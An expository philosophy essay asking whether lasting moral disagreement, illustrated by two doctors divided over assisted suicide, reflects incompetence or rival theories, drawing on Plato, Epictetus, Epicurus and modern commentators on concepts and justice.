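# Whether persistent moral disagreement shows a failure of competence or a difference of theory

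## What could explain a moral disagreement that does not go away?

A moral disagreement is a conflict between people's convictions about what is right or wrong, good or bad, just or unjust. Some end when one party learns something or thinks again. Others last for years among people who are informed, intelligent and sincere, and philosophers have argued about why since antiquity. Perhaps someone has failed to grasp a moral idea properly or reasons badly about it. Or perhaps everyone involved understands the idea and reasons well enough, but they hold different theories of what it covers.

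Suppose an oncologist and a palliative-care physician are treating a woman who is dying of pancreatic cancer. They agree on her diagnosis, the weeks she probably has left, how well drugs can control her pain, and the fact that she has clearly and repeatedly asked for a prescription to end her life. The law where they work allows it. The oncologist thinks a doctor may write the prescription, and that refusing would be abandoning her. The palliative-care physician thinks it would be wrong for any doctor to write it. They have argued about cases like this for ten years, and neither has changed their mind.

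The doctors are fictional, but their dispute is real. In *Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2019), the American Medical Association's ethics council concluded that supporters and opponents share a commitment to care, compassion, respect and dignity, but draw opposite conclusions from it "in equally good faith". Some physicians think the duty not to abandon a dying patient rules out hastening her death, while others think refusing her sincere request breaches that duty. The council's explanation is convenient for an association with members on both sides, and other explanations should be considered before anyone accepts it.

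### Six explanations

One of the doctors may have made a slip, which is a failure to apply something the doctor already knows and accepts. The palliative physician, at the end of a double shift, might misread the question as being about euthanasia, where the doctor gives the injection, and say no to that. A slip ends once somebody points it out, so it cannot explain a ten-year argument between colleagues. But it can explain a disagreement that lasts because nobody follows up, as can happen with a questionnaire, where a careless answer looks the same as a sincere one.

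Or one of them may lack a fact, even though they agree on the medical ones. The palliative physician may oppose the prescription because he expects legal assisted death to spread to people who are poor, depressed or under pressure from relatives. Evidence bears on this prediction, but the American Medical Association's council found that evidence in dispute. Some researchers saw no sign that the practice targets vulnerable groups, while critics called the data flawed, inadequate or distorted. Dutch findings pointed both ways. Doctors there were more likely to reject requests from people who lived alone, yet nearly 4 percent of the patients who obtained euthanasia or assisted suicide reported only psychological suffering. Two doctors who read those figures differently can seem to disagree about morality when they actually disagree about how a law works in practice.

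A moral disagreement can persist even when people agree on the facts, as the American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates his point with two medical researchers who agree that two treatments may each cure a different disease but disagree about which disease should get the limited money.

A third possibility is poor reasoning or bias. Folke Tersman's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the commonly suspected causes: self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. The palliative physician may have built a career on the claim that good symptom control makes lethal prescriptions unnecessary, and would have something to lose by being wrong. The oncologist may be generalising from one terrible death last spring. The psychiatrist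 Harvey Chochinov, whom the council quotes, thought neither side "immune from impulses shaped more by ideology" than by understanding. But what counts as a bias is not always obvious. Many philosophers treat emotion as a distortion, while others think it sometimes helps people see what matters. On the second view, the palliative physician's revulsion at handing over a lethal dose might be a kind of evidence.

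Now suppose a trainee joins the argument and says that the prescription is wrong on one side of the state line and fine on the other, so there is nothing to discuss. When the doctors ask whether the law itself might be wrong, he thinks they are asking about legislative procedure. He is using "wrong" to mean "illegal" and does not seem to have the moral concept. He lacks conceptual competence, which means grasping a concept well enough to think and talk with it, whether or not one can define it. His first statement alone does not show this, because a philosopher could say the same thing as a considered theory, on which morality is nothing over and above law. Unlike the trainee, the philosopher understands the question about bad laws and has an answer to it. The two doctors are not much like the trainee either, since each can restate the other's argument and could probably predict the other's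 verdict on the next patient.

The two doctors might instead be using one word for two things. The council worried about this because "aid in dying" can describe euthanasia or hospice care as well as a lethal prescription, so it kept the harsher but more precise "physician assisted suicide". If one doctor says that medicine should offer aid in dying and means hospice, while the other says it should not and means lethal drugs, they may approve of all the same acts. Replacing the term with a description of the act would settle that kind of dispute. It does not settle this one, because the two doctors still disagree about "writing a prescription for a lethal drug that the patient will take herself". The word "wrong" is harder to replace in this way, because any replacement would have to serve the same purpose.

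The remaining explanation is a difference of moral theory. The oncologist holds that doctors exist to relieve suffering on the patient's terms, which can include an earlier death. The palliative physician holds that a healer's role excludes supplying the means of death, whatever the patient wants. Each view counts as a theory, even if unwritten, because it gives reasons, applies well beyond this patient, and fits with the doctor's other beliefs.

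Slips, bad reasoning and a defective grasp of a concept are failures of competence. But a competent person can lack a fact, and two competent people can talk past each other. Most real arguments involve several of these six explanations. Stevenson's example was a wage dispute in which a union and a company want different things and also disagree about the cost of living and the company's earnings.

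### Three things called competence

Calling someone a competent moral judge can mean that they grasp the concepts, that they reason well, or that they are reliable, meaning that their moral judgements tend to be true. A standard picture of reasoning well is the method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* attributes to the political philosopher John Rawls. One starts with judgements about cases made in circumstances fit for moral thought, looks for general principles that would accommodate them, and revises the judgements and principles in light of each other until they fit.

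A person can have conceptual competence and reason skillfully but still be unreliable. Suppose every case has a true answer, and over ten years the two doctors have disagreed on a hundred cases, with one saying "permissible" and the other "not permissible" each time. Exactly one of them is right in each case, so if the oncologist is right in 80, the palliative physician is right in 20. At most one of them can be right more than half the time, even though both understand the words and argue with care. Careful reasoning can still lead to false conclusions when it starts from false premises.

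William Tolhurst built an argument on this possibility in 1987. He claimed that for any moral belief a person holds, there could be someone with the same non-moral beliefs and equal skill in reasoning who believes the opposite. He added two principles about justification, which together imply that a belief is unjustified if someone alike in every relevant respect could reject it. It follows that no moral belief is justified, at least if such beliefs aim to describe an objective moral reality. Tolhurst thought the best escape was to posit a special ability to detect moral truth, beyond being informed and reasoning well. He warned that anyone who does so incurs "a significant theoretical debt", and he left open whether they could justify the posit. He judged the argument inconclusive, but the proposed escape still shows how someone could be well informed and reason well without being reliable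 about moral truth.

The distinction also matters in ordinary arguments. The ethics council asks that decisions of conscience rest on values that are "substantive, coherent, and reasonably stable", and that physicians be able to say how those values justify what they do. Both doctors would meet this standard. It is a good test of reasoning, but it can't show whose view is true, because a person can hold a false view coherently for a lifetime. If the oncologist calls her colleague incompetent and means only that he usually gets these cases wrong, she is restating their disagreement without explaining it.

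### Sharing a concept

Two people can hold different theories of justice, or of a dignified death, and still be talking about the same thing. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, accounted for this by distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it, a distinction he took from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The concept is what everyone who argues about justice can agree on, which is that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. People disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and a conception of justice is a worked-out answer to those questions. Rawls wrote that the distinction between concept and conception "settles no important questions".

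The distinction between a concept and its conceptions does help with the doctors' disagreement. The council observes that for one patient, dying with dignity means accepting death as gracefully as she can, while for another it means having some control over how death comes. The patients could be using one word with two meanings. But if both would agree that a dignified death is one that befits the person who dies, it looks more like they share one concept and hold different conceptions of it.

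Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, doubts that there is always a common core. Some of Rawls's critics rejected his account of the concept of justice itself, preferring the old formula that justice gives each their due. Theorists also disagree about the basic form of freedom, since some think "free" describes a person alone and others think it relates the person to something else, such as an obstacle. Brun thinks that a shared starting point in ordinary usage and conviction may be enough, even without a shared definition. An example is agreement that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not. By this looser standard the two doctors easily share the concept of wrongness, since both think it wrong to kill a patient for her money and right to give her morphine for her pain.

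The extension of a term is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "prime number" contains 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The doctors nearly agree about the extension of "permissible". Both would include switching off a ventilator at the patient's request, but they disagree about prescribing a lethal drug. Other rivals agree about the extension but disagree about the reason. Two physicians might both refuse to write the prescription, one because life is God's to take and the other because patients would stop trusting doctors. A moral theory explains both what a moral term applies to and why.

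Tersman calls a disagreement radical if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers could hope to achieve. The age of a dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether it is radical. Better data on safeguards might resolve a ten-year dispute, and a dispute that began yesterday could be radical. If favourable circumstances include a firm grasp of the concepts and good reasoning, as they presumably do, then a radical disagreement cannot come from a lack of either, though one party might still be unreliable. How much actual moral disagreement is radical is an unsettled and largely empirical question.

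### What the doctors are doing when they disagree

Philosophers also differ about what a moral disagreement is. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or does. On their view, the doctors have incompatible beliefs about the same question, like two people who disagree about the age of the Earth, and at least one doctor is mistaken.

Relativists typically hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on standards that vary between people or groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists Gilbert Harman and David Wong among the view's prominent defenders. On a simple version of relativism, each doctor states what his or her own standards permit, so both may be right. The relativist then has to explain why they still seem to disagree.

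Non-cognitivists such as Stevenson hold that a moral judgement mainly expresses an attitude, which is a state of being for or against something. On this view, the doctors disagree because their attitudes cannot both be satisfied and neither doctor is willing to leave the other's unchallenged.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgements are claims that can be true or false. But they also hold, as Richard Joyce's *Error theory* states, that the world lacks the properties, such as wrongness, that would make those claims true. If they are right, the doctor who calls the prescription wrong and the doctor who calls it a duty are both mistaken.

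Some of the six explanations mean different things under different positions. Under simple relativism, a difference of theory is close to two people using one word with two meanings. For Stevenson, it may ultimately be a disagreement in attitude that no argument is guaranteed to resolve. If the error theorists are right, nobody is reliable about which acts are wrong, because no act is wrong. Still, as Tersman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of these positions largely agree about which disputes are paradigm cases and how people in them behave, so they can discuss the causes of a disagreement without first settling its nature.

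### Why the diagnosis matters

The two doctors have to keep working together, and how each should respond to the other depends on which explanation is correct. If the palliative physician has made a slip or a bad inference, his colleague should correct him. If someone lacks the concept, as the trainee does, the doctors can teach him, but they have reason to ignore his vote on the moral question until he learns it. If the disagreement comes from a missing fact, either doctor may be the one who needs to learn it. If they hold different theories, each can still learn from the other, since a capable opponent may have noticed a consideration that the other's theory leaves out. When they run out of arguments, they can bargain. For example, the palliative physician could step back from the case and the oncologist could take it over.

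Professional bodies face the choice on a larger scale. The American Medical Association's council recommended leaving the association's code of ethics unchanged because one existing opinion expressed the case against assisted suicide and another the moral basis for supporting it. The American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine adopted "studied neutrality", neither endorsing nor opposing the practice, and critics answered that such a stance is not neutral and can look like acquiescence. Both approaches accommodate a disagreement between competent people and would make little sense as responses to a mistake.

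Developers train some AI systems by combining the judgements of raters, the people who assess the systems' outputs. When a rater dissents on a moral question, the developers must also choose whether to treat the dissent as a mistake to filter out or as a competent person's different view.

Mistaking a difference of theory for a failure of competence does harm, and so does the reverse. If a hospital decided that the palliative physician was confused, it might send him on an ethics course and lose the only person on the ward who kept asking what the policy would mean for the next patient. Treating the trainee as a moral theorist would leave the hospital negotiating with someone who had not yet understood the question.

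## Does someone who cannot define justice lack the concept of it?

Neither of the two doctors could give a definition of "wrong" that would hold up under hard questioning. If that meant they lacked the concept, they would be no better off than the trainee, and neither would almost anyone else who has argued about right and wrong. In Plato's dialogue *Laches*, the Athenian philosopher Socrates asks two generals, Laches and Nicias, what bravery is. They expect the question to be easy, since they have spent their careers among brave men. Laches says that a brave man stands his ground, and Socrates reminds him of troops who fight bravely while retreating. The later answers fail too, and everyone, including Socrates, agrees that none of them knows what bravery is.

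The generals may use the word "bravery" without knowing what it means. Or they may fully understand the word but lack an account of what bravery is, which is harder to get. Some of Plato's remarks about disagreement seem to favour the first explanation.

### Iron, silver and justice

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated 1914), Socrates observes that everyone understands the same thing when someone says "iron" or "silver", but that we "disagree with each other and with ourselves" when someone says "justice" or "goodness". In the *Euthyphro*, he says that people can settle disagreements about number by counting, about size by measuring, and about weight by weighing. He knows of no such procedure for the disputes that turn people into enemies, which are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad.

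Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant who had committed a murder. The father tied the servant up and sent for advice about what to do, and the man died in his bonds before the answer came. Socrates says that nobody in a law court dares to argue that a wrongdoer should escape the penalty. People argue about who did wrong, what he did and when. So Euthyphro and his father's defenders share a principle connecting wrongdoing with punishment, but disagree about whether this death was wrongful. They could hardly share the principle without a common understanding of "wrong". Disputes like theirs therefore don't show that "just", unlike "iron", has no common meaning.

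### Does disagreement show ignorance?

Socrates draws a stronger conclusion from moral disagreement in *Alcibiades 1* (translated 1927), a dialogue attributed to Plato. His argument is worth examining whoever wrote it. According to Jirsa (2009), in *Authenticity of the Alcibiades I*, ancient authorities generally accepted the dialogue as Plato's, but scholars have been divided since Friedrich Schleiermacher challenged this in 1809.

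Alcibiades is a confident young man about to start advising the Athenian Assembly. He says he learned what justice is from ordinary people, just as he learned Greek from them. Socrates replies with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary people disagree about which people and acts are just.
2. People who disagree about something do not know it.
3. So ordinary people do not know what is just.
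4. Nobody can teach what they do not know.
5. So Alcibiades cannot have learned what is just from ordinary people.

Socrates supports the first step by citing the Trojan War and the battles of Tanagra and Coronea, where Alcibiades' father died. He says that people kill each other in battle over justice but not over questions of health.

The second step, from disagreement to ignorance, looks false. If one person says that seven and five make twelve and another says thirteen, they disagree, but one of them knows the answer. Lott (2020), in *Disagreement and Knowledge*, tries several ways of defending the step. Socrates might mean only that the public as a body lacks knowledge, or that at least one side in each dispute lacks it. Both claims are plausible, but under either one, some individual Athenian could still have known what justice is and taught Alcibiades. The ancient commentator Proclus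 took Socrates to mean that ordinary people also contradict themselves. That would show that each of them is ignorant, but then their quarrels with one another, which Socrates spends most of the passage describing, would add nothing to the argument.

Lott's own solution has two parts. First, Socrates means systematic disagreements, in which each side has heard the other's reasons, the dispute belongs to a wider one, and it has lasted. Second, he assumes, as he states soon afterwards, that anyone who knows a subject can persuade others about it, one at a time or in a crowd, as a teacher of arithmetic does. If that were true, anyone who knew what was just would have persuaded the others by now, so a long quarrel would show that nobody knew. Descartes later argued similarly that if one man's reasoning were certain and evident, he would eventually convince his opponent.

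The assumption that people with knowledge can persuade others is too optimistic. Lott points out that in Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates acknowledges that an orator can persuade a crowd more successfully than an expert. The ten-year argument between the oncologist and the palliative physician is systematic in Lott's sense, yet one of them could have been right most of the time without ever persuading the other. Lott suggests that the argument is stronger if *epistēmē*, the Greek word used here for knowledge, means something closer to understanding, which includes being able to explain and defend one's beliefs. Long disagreement among unbiased people who want the truth would then be some evidence that they lack understanding. This is more plausible, but it applies only to unbiased people who want the truth, and the armies at Troy don't clearly fit that description.

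Even a sound version of Socrates' argument would not show that anyone lacks the concept of justice. His other examples of things ordinary people do not know are which horses are good runners and which people are healthy. Two people who bet on different horses both know what a good runner is, since otherwise they would not be disagreeing about the same question. Socrates also suggests, however, that knowing Greek consists in agreeing about things like what is stone and what is wood. By that standard, Greeks who fought over justice would not know the Greek word for it. He does not draw that conclusion, and the example of the horses is a good reason not to.

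### Theopompus and the doctors

In *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments*, Epictetus reports that the orator Theopompus, who was probably the historian from Chios, accused Plato of confusing having a concept with being able to define it. Theopompus asked whether nobody had used the words "good" and "just" before Plato, or whether people had been making empty noises. He thought they had obviously meant something, so they did not need Plato's definitions.

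Irwin (2024) extends the complaint in *The Place of Concepts in Socratic Inquiry*. To recognise a definition of justice as correct, people would have to check it against their judgements about which things are just and why. But anyone who can make those judgements already has the concept. So if the purpose of a definition is to give people the concept, they no longer need the definition by the time they can tell it is correct.

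The objection works only if that is the purpose, and Socrates' behaviour suggests it is not. He says he cannot define these things either, yet in the *Crito* he argues at length about whether breaking the law is just, and plainly thinks he and Crito understand each other. Irwin admits this is not decisive, because Socrates might be inconsistent.

Epictetus, a Stoic of the first and second centuries CE, gave a different reply. He agreed with Theopompus that people meant something by "good" and "just" before Plato, because everyone has a preconception (*prolēpsis*) of them, a general notion that comes before inquiry. But people also talked about "healthy" and "unhealthy" before Hippocrates, and nobody concludes that medicine was unnecessary. Doctors all have a preconception of health, yet one tells a patient to fast and another tells him to eat, and one bleeds him while another uses cupping.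 They are applying the same notion to the same patient, and in Epictetus' view at least some of them are applying it badly.

Epictetus thought that moral preconceptions never contradict one another, and that conflict begins only when people apply them to particular cases. Harland's *Judeans, Syrians, and Egyptians* (2022) collects passages in which Epictetus illustrates this with the customs of different peoples. Judeans, Syrians, Egyptians and Romans all agree that holiness comes before everything else, but they disagree about whether eating pork is holy or unholy. In Homer's *Iliad*, Agamemnon and Achilles both accept that people should do what is good and appropriate, but disagree about whether Agamemnon must return the captive Chryseis to her father.

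Epictetus argues that if the Egyptians are right about food, the others must be wrong, and that one of the two Greek heroes is certainly misapplying his preconception. He therefore rejects the tolerant view that each people is right by its own customs. In another discourse, in the Perseids collection, he says that philosophy begins when people distrust what merely seems right to them and look for a rule, as they once discovered the balance for weights. This could answer the *Euthyphro*. People had to invent scales before they could settle an argument by weighing, so the lack of a moral measure may show only that nobody has found one yet.

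Epictetus's claim that preconceptions never conflict is partly true by stipulation. On Irwin's reading, when two of them seem to clash, Epictetus concludes either that one was not a real preconception or that somebody has not yet properly worked out what it contains. No disagreement could then count as evidence against him, so the claim is better read as a rule for inquiry than as a finding about what people believe. The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks, because a patient who fasts will recover or die whatever the doctors think, but the four peoples have no comparable event that would settle whether pork is unholy.

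It is also unclear whether "misapplying a preconception" is a failure of competence. Epictetus suggests it is when he says that education means learning to apply preconceptions correctly. But a doctor who prescribes fasting and one who prescribes food may be equally well trained and disagree about what the disease is. Epictetus describes the careless doctor and the doctor with a rival theory in the same way, and rules out only that either of them lacks the concept of health.

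### What gold looks like and what gold is

Aristotle's distinction between nominal and real definitions explains how someone can have a concept and still be unable to say what the thing is. A nominal definition states what people take a word to signify when they start inquiring. A real definition states what the thing turns out to be, and it should explain the features people noticed at the start. Suppose people begin by using "gold" for a shiny yellow metal, then discover that some of the shiny yellow pieces are iron pyrites, or fool's gold, which has a different inner constitution. They stop counting the pyrites as gold, rather than concluding that there are two sorts of gold, because they had always meant the word to name a natural kind of metal, whatever its inner nature turned out to be. Goldsmiths had the concept of gold for thousands of years without being able to state that nature.

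Some words, such as Irwin's examples "fashionable" and "saucepan", don't work like this. Fashionable things have no hidden nature to discover, and no fact about the inner nature of saucepans settles whether a certain pan is a shallow saucepan or a deep frying pan. So the comparison with gold helps only if justice has a nature to find. Moral realists think it does. On a simple relativism, "just" would be more like "fashionable", with no hidden nature for a real definition to describe.

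Irwin argues that Aristotle was right to think Socrates was looking for real definitions. Socrates asks for the one form by which all pious things are pious, which sounds like a request for an explanation rather than the meaning of a word. He also reaches conclusions that hardly anyone accepts, and he never tells the people who reject them that they must be talking about something else.

The end of the *Laches* is Irwin's most interesting evidence. Everyone agrees at the start that bravery is the part of virtue concerned with danger. Nicias later proposes that bravery is knowledge of what to fear and what to be confident about, which are future evils and future goods. But someone who understands good and evil understands them whenever they occur, so bravery would be knowledge of all goods and evils. Anyone with that knowledge would have every virtue, so bravery would be the whole of virtue,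 not just a part of it. If the concept of bravery included being only a part of virtue, Socrates would have to say that bravery as people conceive of it does not exist. He says something like that in the *Protagoras* about acting against one's better judgement, but he never says it about bravery. Irwin infers that Socrates can treat the starting assumption as a belief about bravery that inquiry might correct, much as people corrected the belief that every shiny yellow metal is gold.

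The inference is not secure, because Socrates does not endorse the conclusion either. He points out the contradiction and the conversation ends. Irwin has to assemble the rest of the theory from other dialogues, and he reports that David Charles reads one of them, the *Meno*, in the opposite way. According to Charles, Socrates there treats a real definition as necessary for having the concept because he has not noticed that the two are different. *Socrates' Pursuit of Definitions* (Wolfsdorf 2020) gives Irwin some support. On its account, Socrates tests a proposed definition against what he already believes about the thing, which he could not do without some grasp of what he was trying to define. Whatever Plato had in mind, the example of the goldsmiths shows that people can have a concept without a real definition, and Theopompus was right that they can talk meaningfully without one.

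### Three theories of justice

The same distinction makes sense of a quarrel over whether justice is worth having. Three of Plato's characters respond differently to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Justice is a virtue.
2. A virtue benefits the person who has it.
3. Justice requires acts that benefit other people.
4. Those acts leave the person who does them worse off.

Thrasymachus, in the first book of the *Republic*, gives up the first claim. Everson's *Thrasymachus on Justice, Rulers, and Laws in Republic I* sets out how Thrasymachus calls justice the advantage of the stronger and later "the good of another". He agrees with Socrates that a real virtue must benefit the person who has it, but he thinks justice does not, so he denies that it is a virtue. Callicles, in the *Gorgias*, gives up the third claim. He thinks real justice benefits the person who has it, so it cannot consist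 in serving others, and the rules requiring the strong to hold back are only a convention. Socrates gives up the fourth. He holds that the acts Thrasymachus thinks harmful to the just person are good for that person, and Plato spends most of the *Republic* trying to show why.

Many modern readers would give up the second claim instead, and they can do so without misunderstanding the word "virtue". Irwin notes that a competent speaker can doubt whether a brave act that kills you was good for you. The people Socrates questions usually agree that virtues are beneficial without settling who benefits. Socrates argues that virtues benefit the person who has them, because people want everything else for the sake of their own happiness and so must want the virtues for that reason too, but someone can reject this argument and still understand what a virtue is.

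All three men think there is such a thing as justice, and at least two of them, Thrasymachus and Socrates, have the same thing in mind. Thrasymachus complains that the just man pays more tax than the unjust man and does worse in business partnerships. Socrates can accept that a just man pays his taxes and deals fairly with his partners, but he denies that this makes the man worse off. If Thrasymachus had used "justice" for something else, Socrates would have had no reason to contradict him.

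### How much agreement is enough?

Irwin's reading yields a test for whether two people share a concept. They should broadly agree about which things it applies to, over a range of examples, and about the generalisations that determine this. For bravery, they should mostly count the same people as brave and agree that bravery has to do with facing danger. Someone who said that bravery was the virtue of neat handwriting would fail, and we could reject his claim without gathering evidence about brave people. The oncologist and the palliative physician easily pass this test.

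It is harder to tell whether Callicles shares the ordinary concept of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* presents the two men as sharing one challenge to conventional morality, but Callicles disagrees with ordinary opinion about far more cases than Thrasymachus does. In *Callicles’ speech on Nature and Justice in Plato’s Gorgias* he dismisses popular notions of right as "not natural, but only conventional". He thinks it is naturally just for the stronger to take more, and he cites Heracles driving off Geryon's cattle without paying for them, which most people would call theft. Still, he seems to be disagreeing with them about justice rather than just borrowing the word to praise power. He knows which acts other people call just, and he argues that they are wrong about them. He also means that Heracles was entitled to the cattle, which his opponents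 deny.

The trainee has the opposite profile to Callicles. He uses "wrong" to mean "illegal", and since the law forbids murder, theft and fraud, he will give the same verdict as the doctors in most serious cases. On a test that simply counted cases, he would do much better than Callicles, although the trainee is the one who lacks the concept. He fails to grasp the generalisation that it makes sense to ask whether a law is itself wrong.

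Generalisations should therefore count for more than cases, but it is hard to say which ones. "Justice is a virtue" and "Bravery is only one part of virtue" look like good candidates, but Thrasymachus denies the first and Socrates is at least willing to consider giving up the second. The generalisations that nobody denies, such as Epictetus' claim that the good is something to choose, are so thin that people can share them and agree about little else. Someone can apparently give up any one of the richer generalisations and still have the concept if they keep enough of the others, though surely they cannot give up all of them at once. Irwin speaks of "general agreement" but sets no threshold, and later theories of what it takes to have a concept differ on which beliefs matter.

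Following Epictetus, he also thinks that people cannot decide which of their beliefs belong to the concept until they inquire. They have to compare their beliefs about one virtue with their beliefs about the others and see which survive. So Socrates could not have required Callicles to prove that he had the concept of justice before arguing with him, because Socrates would find that out through the argument.

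## What did Epicurus and Plato disagree about?

Epicurus and Plato never argued with each other, because Epicurus was born about seven years after Plato died (Great Books Guy, *On Diogenes Laertius's Biography of Epicurus*, 2021). Historians reconstruct their dispute about justice from Plato's dialogues, a set of short sayings by Epicurus, and later writers who took sides. Both men had a worked-out theory of justice, and Epicurus also had a theory of how people who share a concept come to disagree. Epicurus taught that pleasure is the goal of life, but some of his critics thought he did not understand the word "pleasure" and so was a poor example of his own theory of disagreement.

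### A contract Plato had already considered

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon sets out a theory of justice that he does not believe, so that Socrates can refute it. According to this theory, people think that doing wrong is good and suffering it is bad, but that the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. After experiencing both, those who are too weak to do wrong without suffering it agree not to wrong one another. They call whatever the agreement commands "just". Justice is a compromise between the best thing, wronging others with impunity, and the worst, being wronged without being able to take revenge. Anyone strong enough would refuse the agreement. Glaucon adds a story about a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and suggests that a just man who had it would steal like everybody else.

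Plato's answer takes up most of the dialogue. Socrates divides the soul into reason, which looks after the whole person, spirit, which gets angry and cares about honour, and appetite, which wants things like food, sex and money. A person is just when each part does its own work, so that reason rules, spirit supports it and appetite goes along. Socrates compares this condition to health, which is worth having for itself as well as for its results. A man who robs his neighbours while wearing the ring has let appetite take over, which is bad for him even if nobody finds out. Near the end, Socrates adds that getting away with it makes the man worse, since punishment might have tamed him.

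Epicurus largely agrees with Glaucon's account of what justice is, and with Plato that being just benefits the just person. In *Principal Doctrines*, he calls the justice of nature a covenant for mutual benefit, in which people agree not to harm one another or be harmed. He says justice does not exist in itself, and is always a compact between people who deal with each other at some time and place. Asmis (2024), in *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, points out that Plato had Callicles use the phrase "justice of nature" for the right of the strong to take more. Epicurus uses it for an agreement that stops them. Plato's theory of Forms is also a plausible target of Epicurus's denial that justice exists in itself, since on that theory an unchanging Justice exists whether or not anyone makes agreements.

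Epicurus made two changes to Glaucon's story, the first of which concerns people's motive for making agreements. O'Keefe's *Justice* (2009) describes people forming communities to escape starvation, exposure and attacks by animals, and then needing agreements to live together without fear. The Roman poet Lucretius tells the longest surviving version, which Robitzsch's *The Origin of Justice* (2024) follows step by step. In it, early humans lived alone and were tough enough to manage. Fire, huts and family life made them softer, and neighbours then agreed, by cries and gestures, not to harm each other and to protect each other's women and children. They were not settling for second best, as the weak people in Glaucon's story were.

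Epicurus's other change is to deny that anyone gains by wronging others in secret. He says that injustice is not bad in itself, but that the wrongdoer can never be confident of escaping detection, even if he has done so countless times, and that this fear lasts until he dies. Lucretius adds that people have given themselves away by talking in their sleep or in a fever.

Fear of getting caught is a weak answer to the ring, which Glaucon introduced to remove any risk of detection. Asmis reports that ancient critics accused Epicurus of exaggerating this fear. She argues that, for Epicurus, penalties are for people who have not understood why compacts are worth keeping, and that the wise always keep them because they have calculated the value of a life free from distress. Epicurus also thought that natural wealth is limited and easy to get, so a wise person with the ring would have little reason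 to steal. That brings him close to Plato, since both trace injustice to disordered desires. But Epicurus cannot say, as Plato can, that a single undetected theft damages the thief, only that the thief did not need the money.

Even so, Epicurus agrees with Socrates, against Thrasymachus, that just acts do not leave the person who does them worse off. The introduction to Robitzsch's *Epicurean Justice* (2024) places the Epicureans between Plato and the sophists for this reason. The Epicureans held that it is always better to be just than unjust, but not always better to obey the law.

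### Where their verdicts part

In Book 4 of the *Republic*, Socrates checks his definition of justice against ordinary opinion. He asks whether a person with a well-ordered soul would embezzle a deposit of gold, rob a temple, steal, betray friends or the city, break oaths, commit adultery, or neglect parents or the gods. Glaucon agrees that such a person would do none of these.

Epicurus would presumably call most of them unjust too, but this is partly a guess, because Asmis finds only two possible examples in the surviving sources of what an Epicurean compact contained. One is an agreement not to kill people, in a report of Hermarchus, who led the school after Epicurus, and the other is Lucretius' agreement to pity the weak. Still, a compact against harm would hardly be worth making if it allowed theft and embezzlement. Neglecting the gods is a likely exception, since Epicurus thought that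 nothing we do can trouble them.

The two theories give different verdicts further from the ordinary cases.

| Case | Plato | Epicurus |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping gold that a neighbour left with you | Unjust | Unjust |
| Raiding, out of greed, a people who refuse all treaties | Unjust, since appetite is in charge | Neither just nor unjust |
| Gorging yourself alone, at nobody's expense | The mark of an unjust soul | Foolish, but not unjust |
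| A cobbler forcing his way into government | Unjust | Unjust only if it breaks a useful agreement |

The verdict on the raid comes from Doctrine 32, under which there is neither justice nor injustice towards animals that cannot make compacts, or towards peoples who cannot or will not make them. Epicurus could still advise against the raid because it would make enemies, but the victims could not complain of injustice. According to Asmis, Hermarchus said it would have been a fine thing to extend justice to animals if they could have made a compact with us.

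The same limit could exclude some human beings. In Lucretius' account, neighbours agreed that everyone should pity the weak, but Robitzsch thinks that "the weak" may mean only their own women and children. On his reading, nothing requires the parties to include a helpless person who threatens nobody and belongs to nobody's family. Plato's definition has no such gap, because it makes justice depend on the condition of the person acting and not on any agreement with the victim. But Plato was not much kinder to foreigners. In the fifth book of the Republic, Socrates wants Greeks to stop enslaving each other and burning each other's houses, but he lets them treat non-Greeks as Greeks were then treating one another.

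The glutton and the cobbler raise a problem for Plato instead. On Asmis' reading, Epicurus assigns the limits people set for themselves to personal virtues such as moderation, and the limits they agree on with others to justice. Plato makes self-imposed limits central to justice. Critics have long objected that this changes the subject, because Glaucon asked why he should not rob people and Socrates answered by describing self-control.

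Plato's best defence against the charge that he invented a private meaning for "just" is Socrates' list of crimes. Socrates uses ordinary verdicts to check that a person with a well-ordered soul is the sort of person people already called just. Someone who had invented a private meaning would have had no reason to check this. The check may fail, since it seems possible for a calm and disciplined person to plan an embezzlement.

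They also disagree about whether justice can change. Suppose two villages share a stream, and a law gives each the water on alternate days. Then the stream moves, and the law leaves one village dry. Epicurus would say the law was just while it served both villages and stopped being just when it didn't, even if nobody repealed it. Plato could agree that the law should go, but he would deny that justice itself had changed. Epicurus partly agrees with him, since he holds in Doctrine 36 that in general justice is the same for everyone, because it is always some mutual benefit, and that only the particulars vary.

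### True concepts and false additions

Epicurus coined the word "preconception", which Epictetus and other Stoics later used for their own theory. Betegh and Tsouna (2024), in *Epicureans on Preconceptions and Other Concepts*, explain where he thought preconceptions came from. In his account, objects constantly give off thin films of atoms, which enter our eyes and minds. When someone has seen many horses, the films leave a pattern in memory that keeps what horses have in common and drops their differences. If we then wonder whether an animal in a field is a horse or a cow, we compare it with these patterns. Epicurus thought all preconceptions were true because reasoning plays no active part in forming them and so cannot distort them. Mistakes come later, when people form opinions and draw inferences.

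His *Letter to Herodotus* turns this into a rule for inquiry. Before asking about anything, people should look to the first notion that goes with the word, so that they can test their opinions against it. The *Letter to Menoeceus* applies the rule to the gods. Everyone conceives of a god as blessed and immortal, but most people also suppose, falsely, that the gods are hostile or interfere in human life. Epicurus thought a blessed being would feel no anger and cause no trouble. Most people therefore have a true concept of god but hold beliefs that contradict it.

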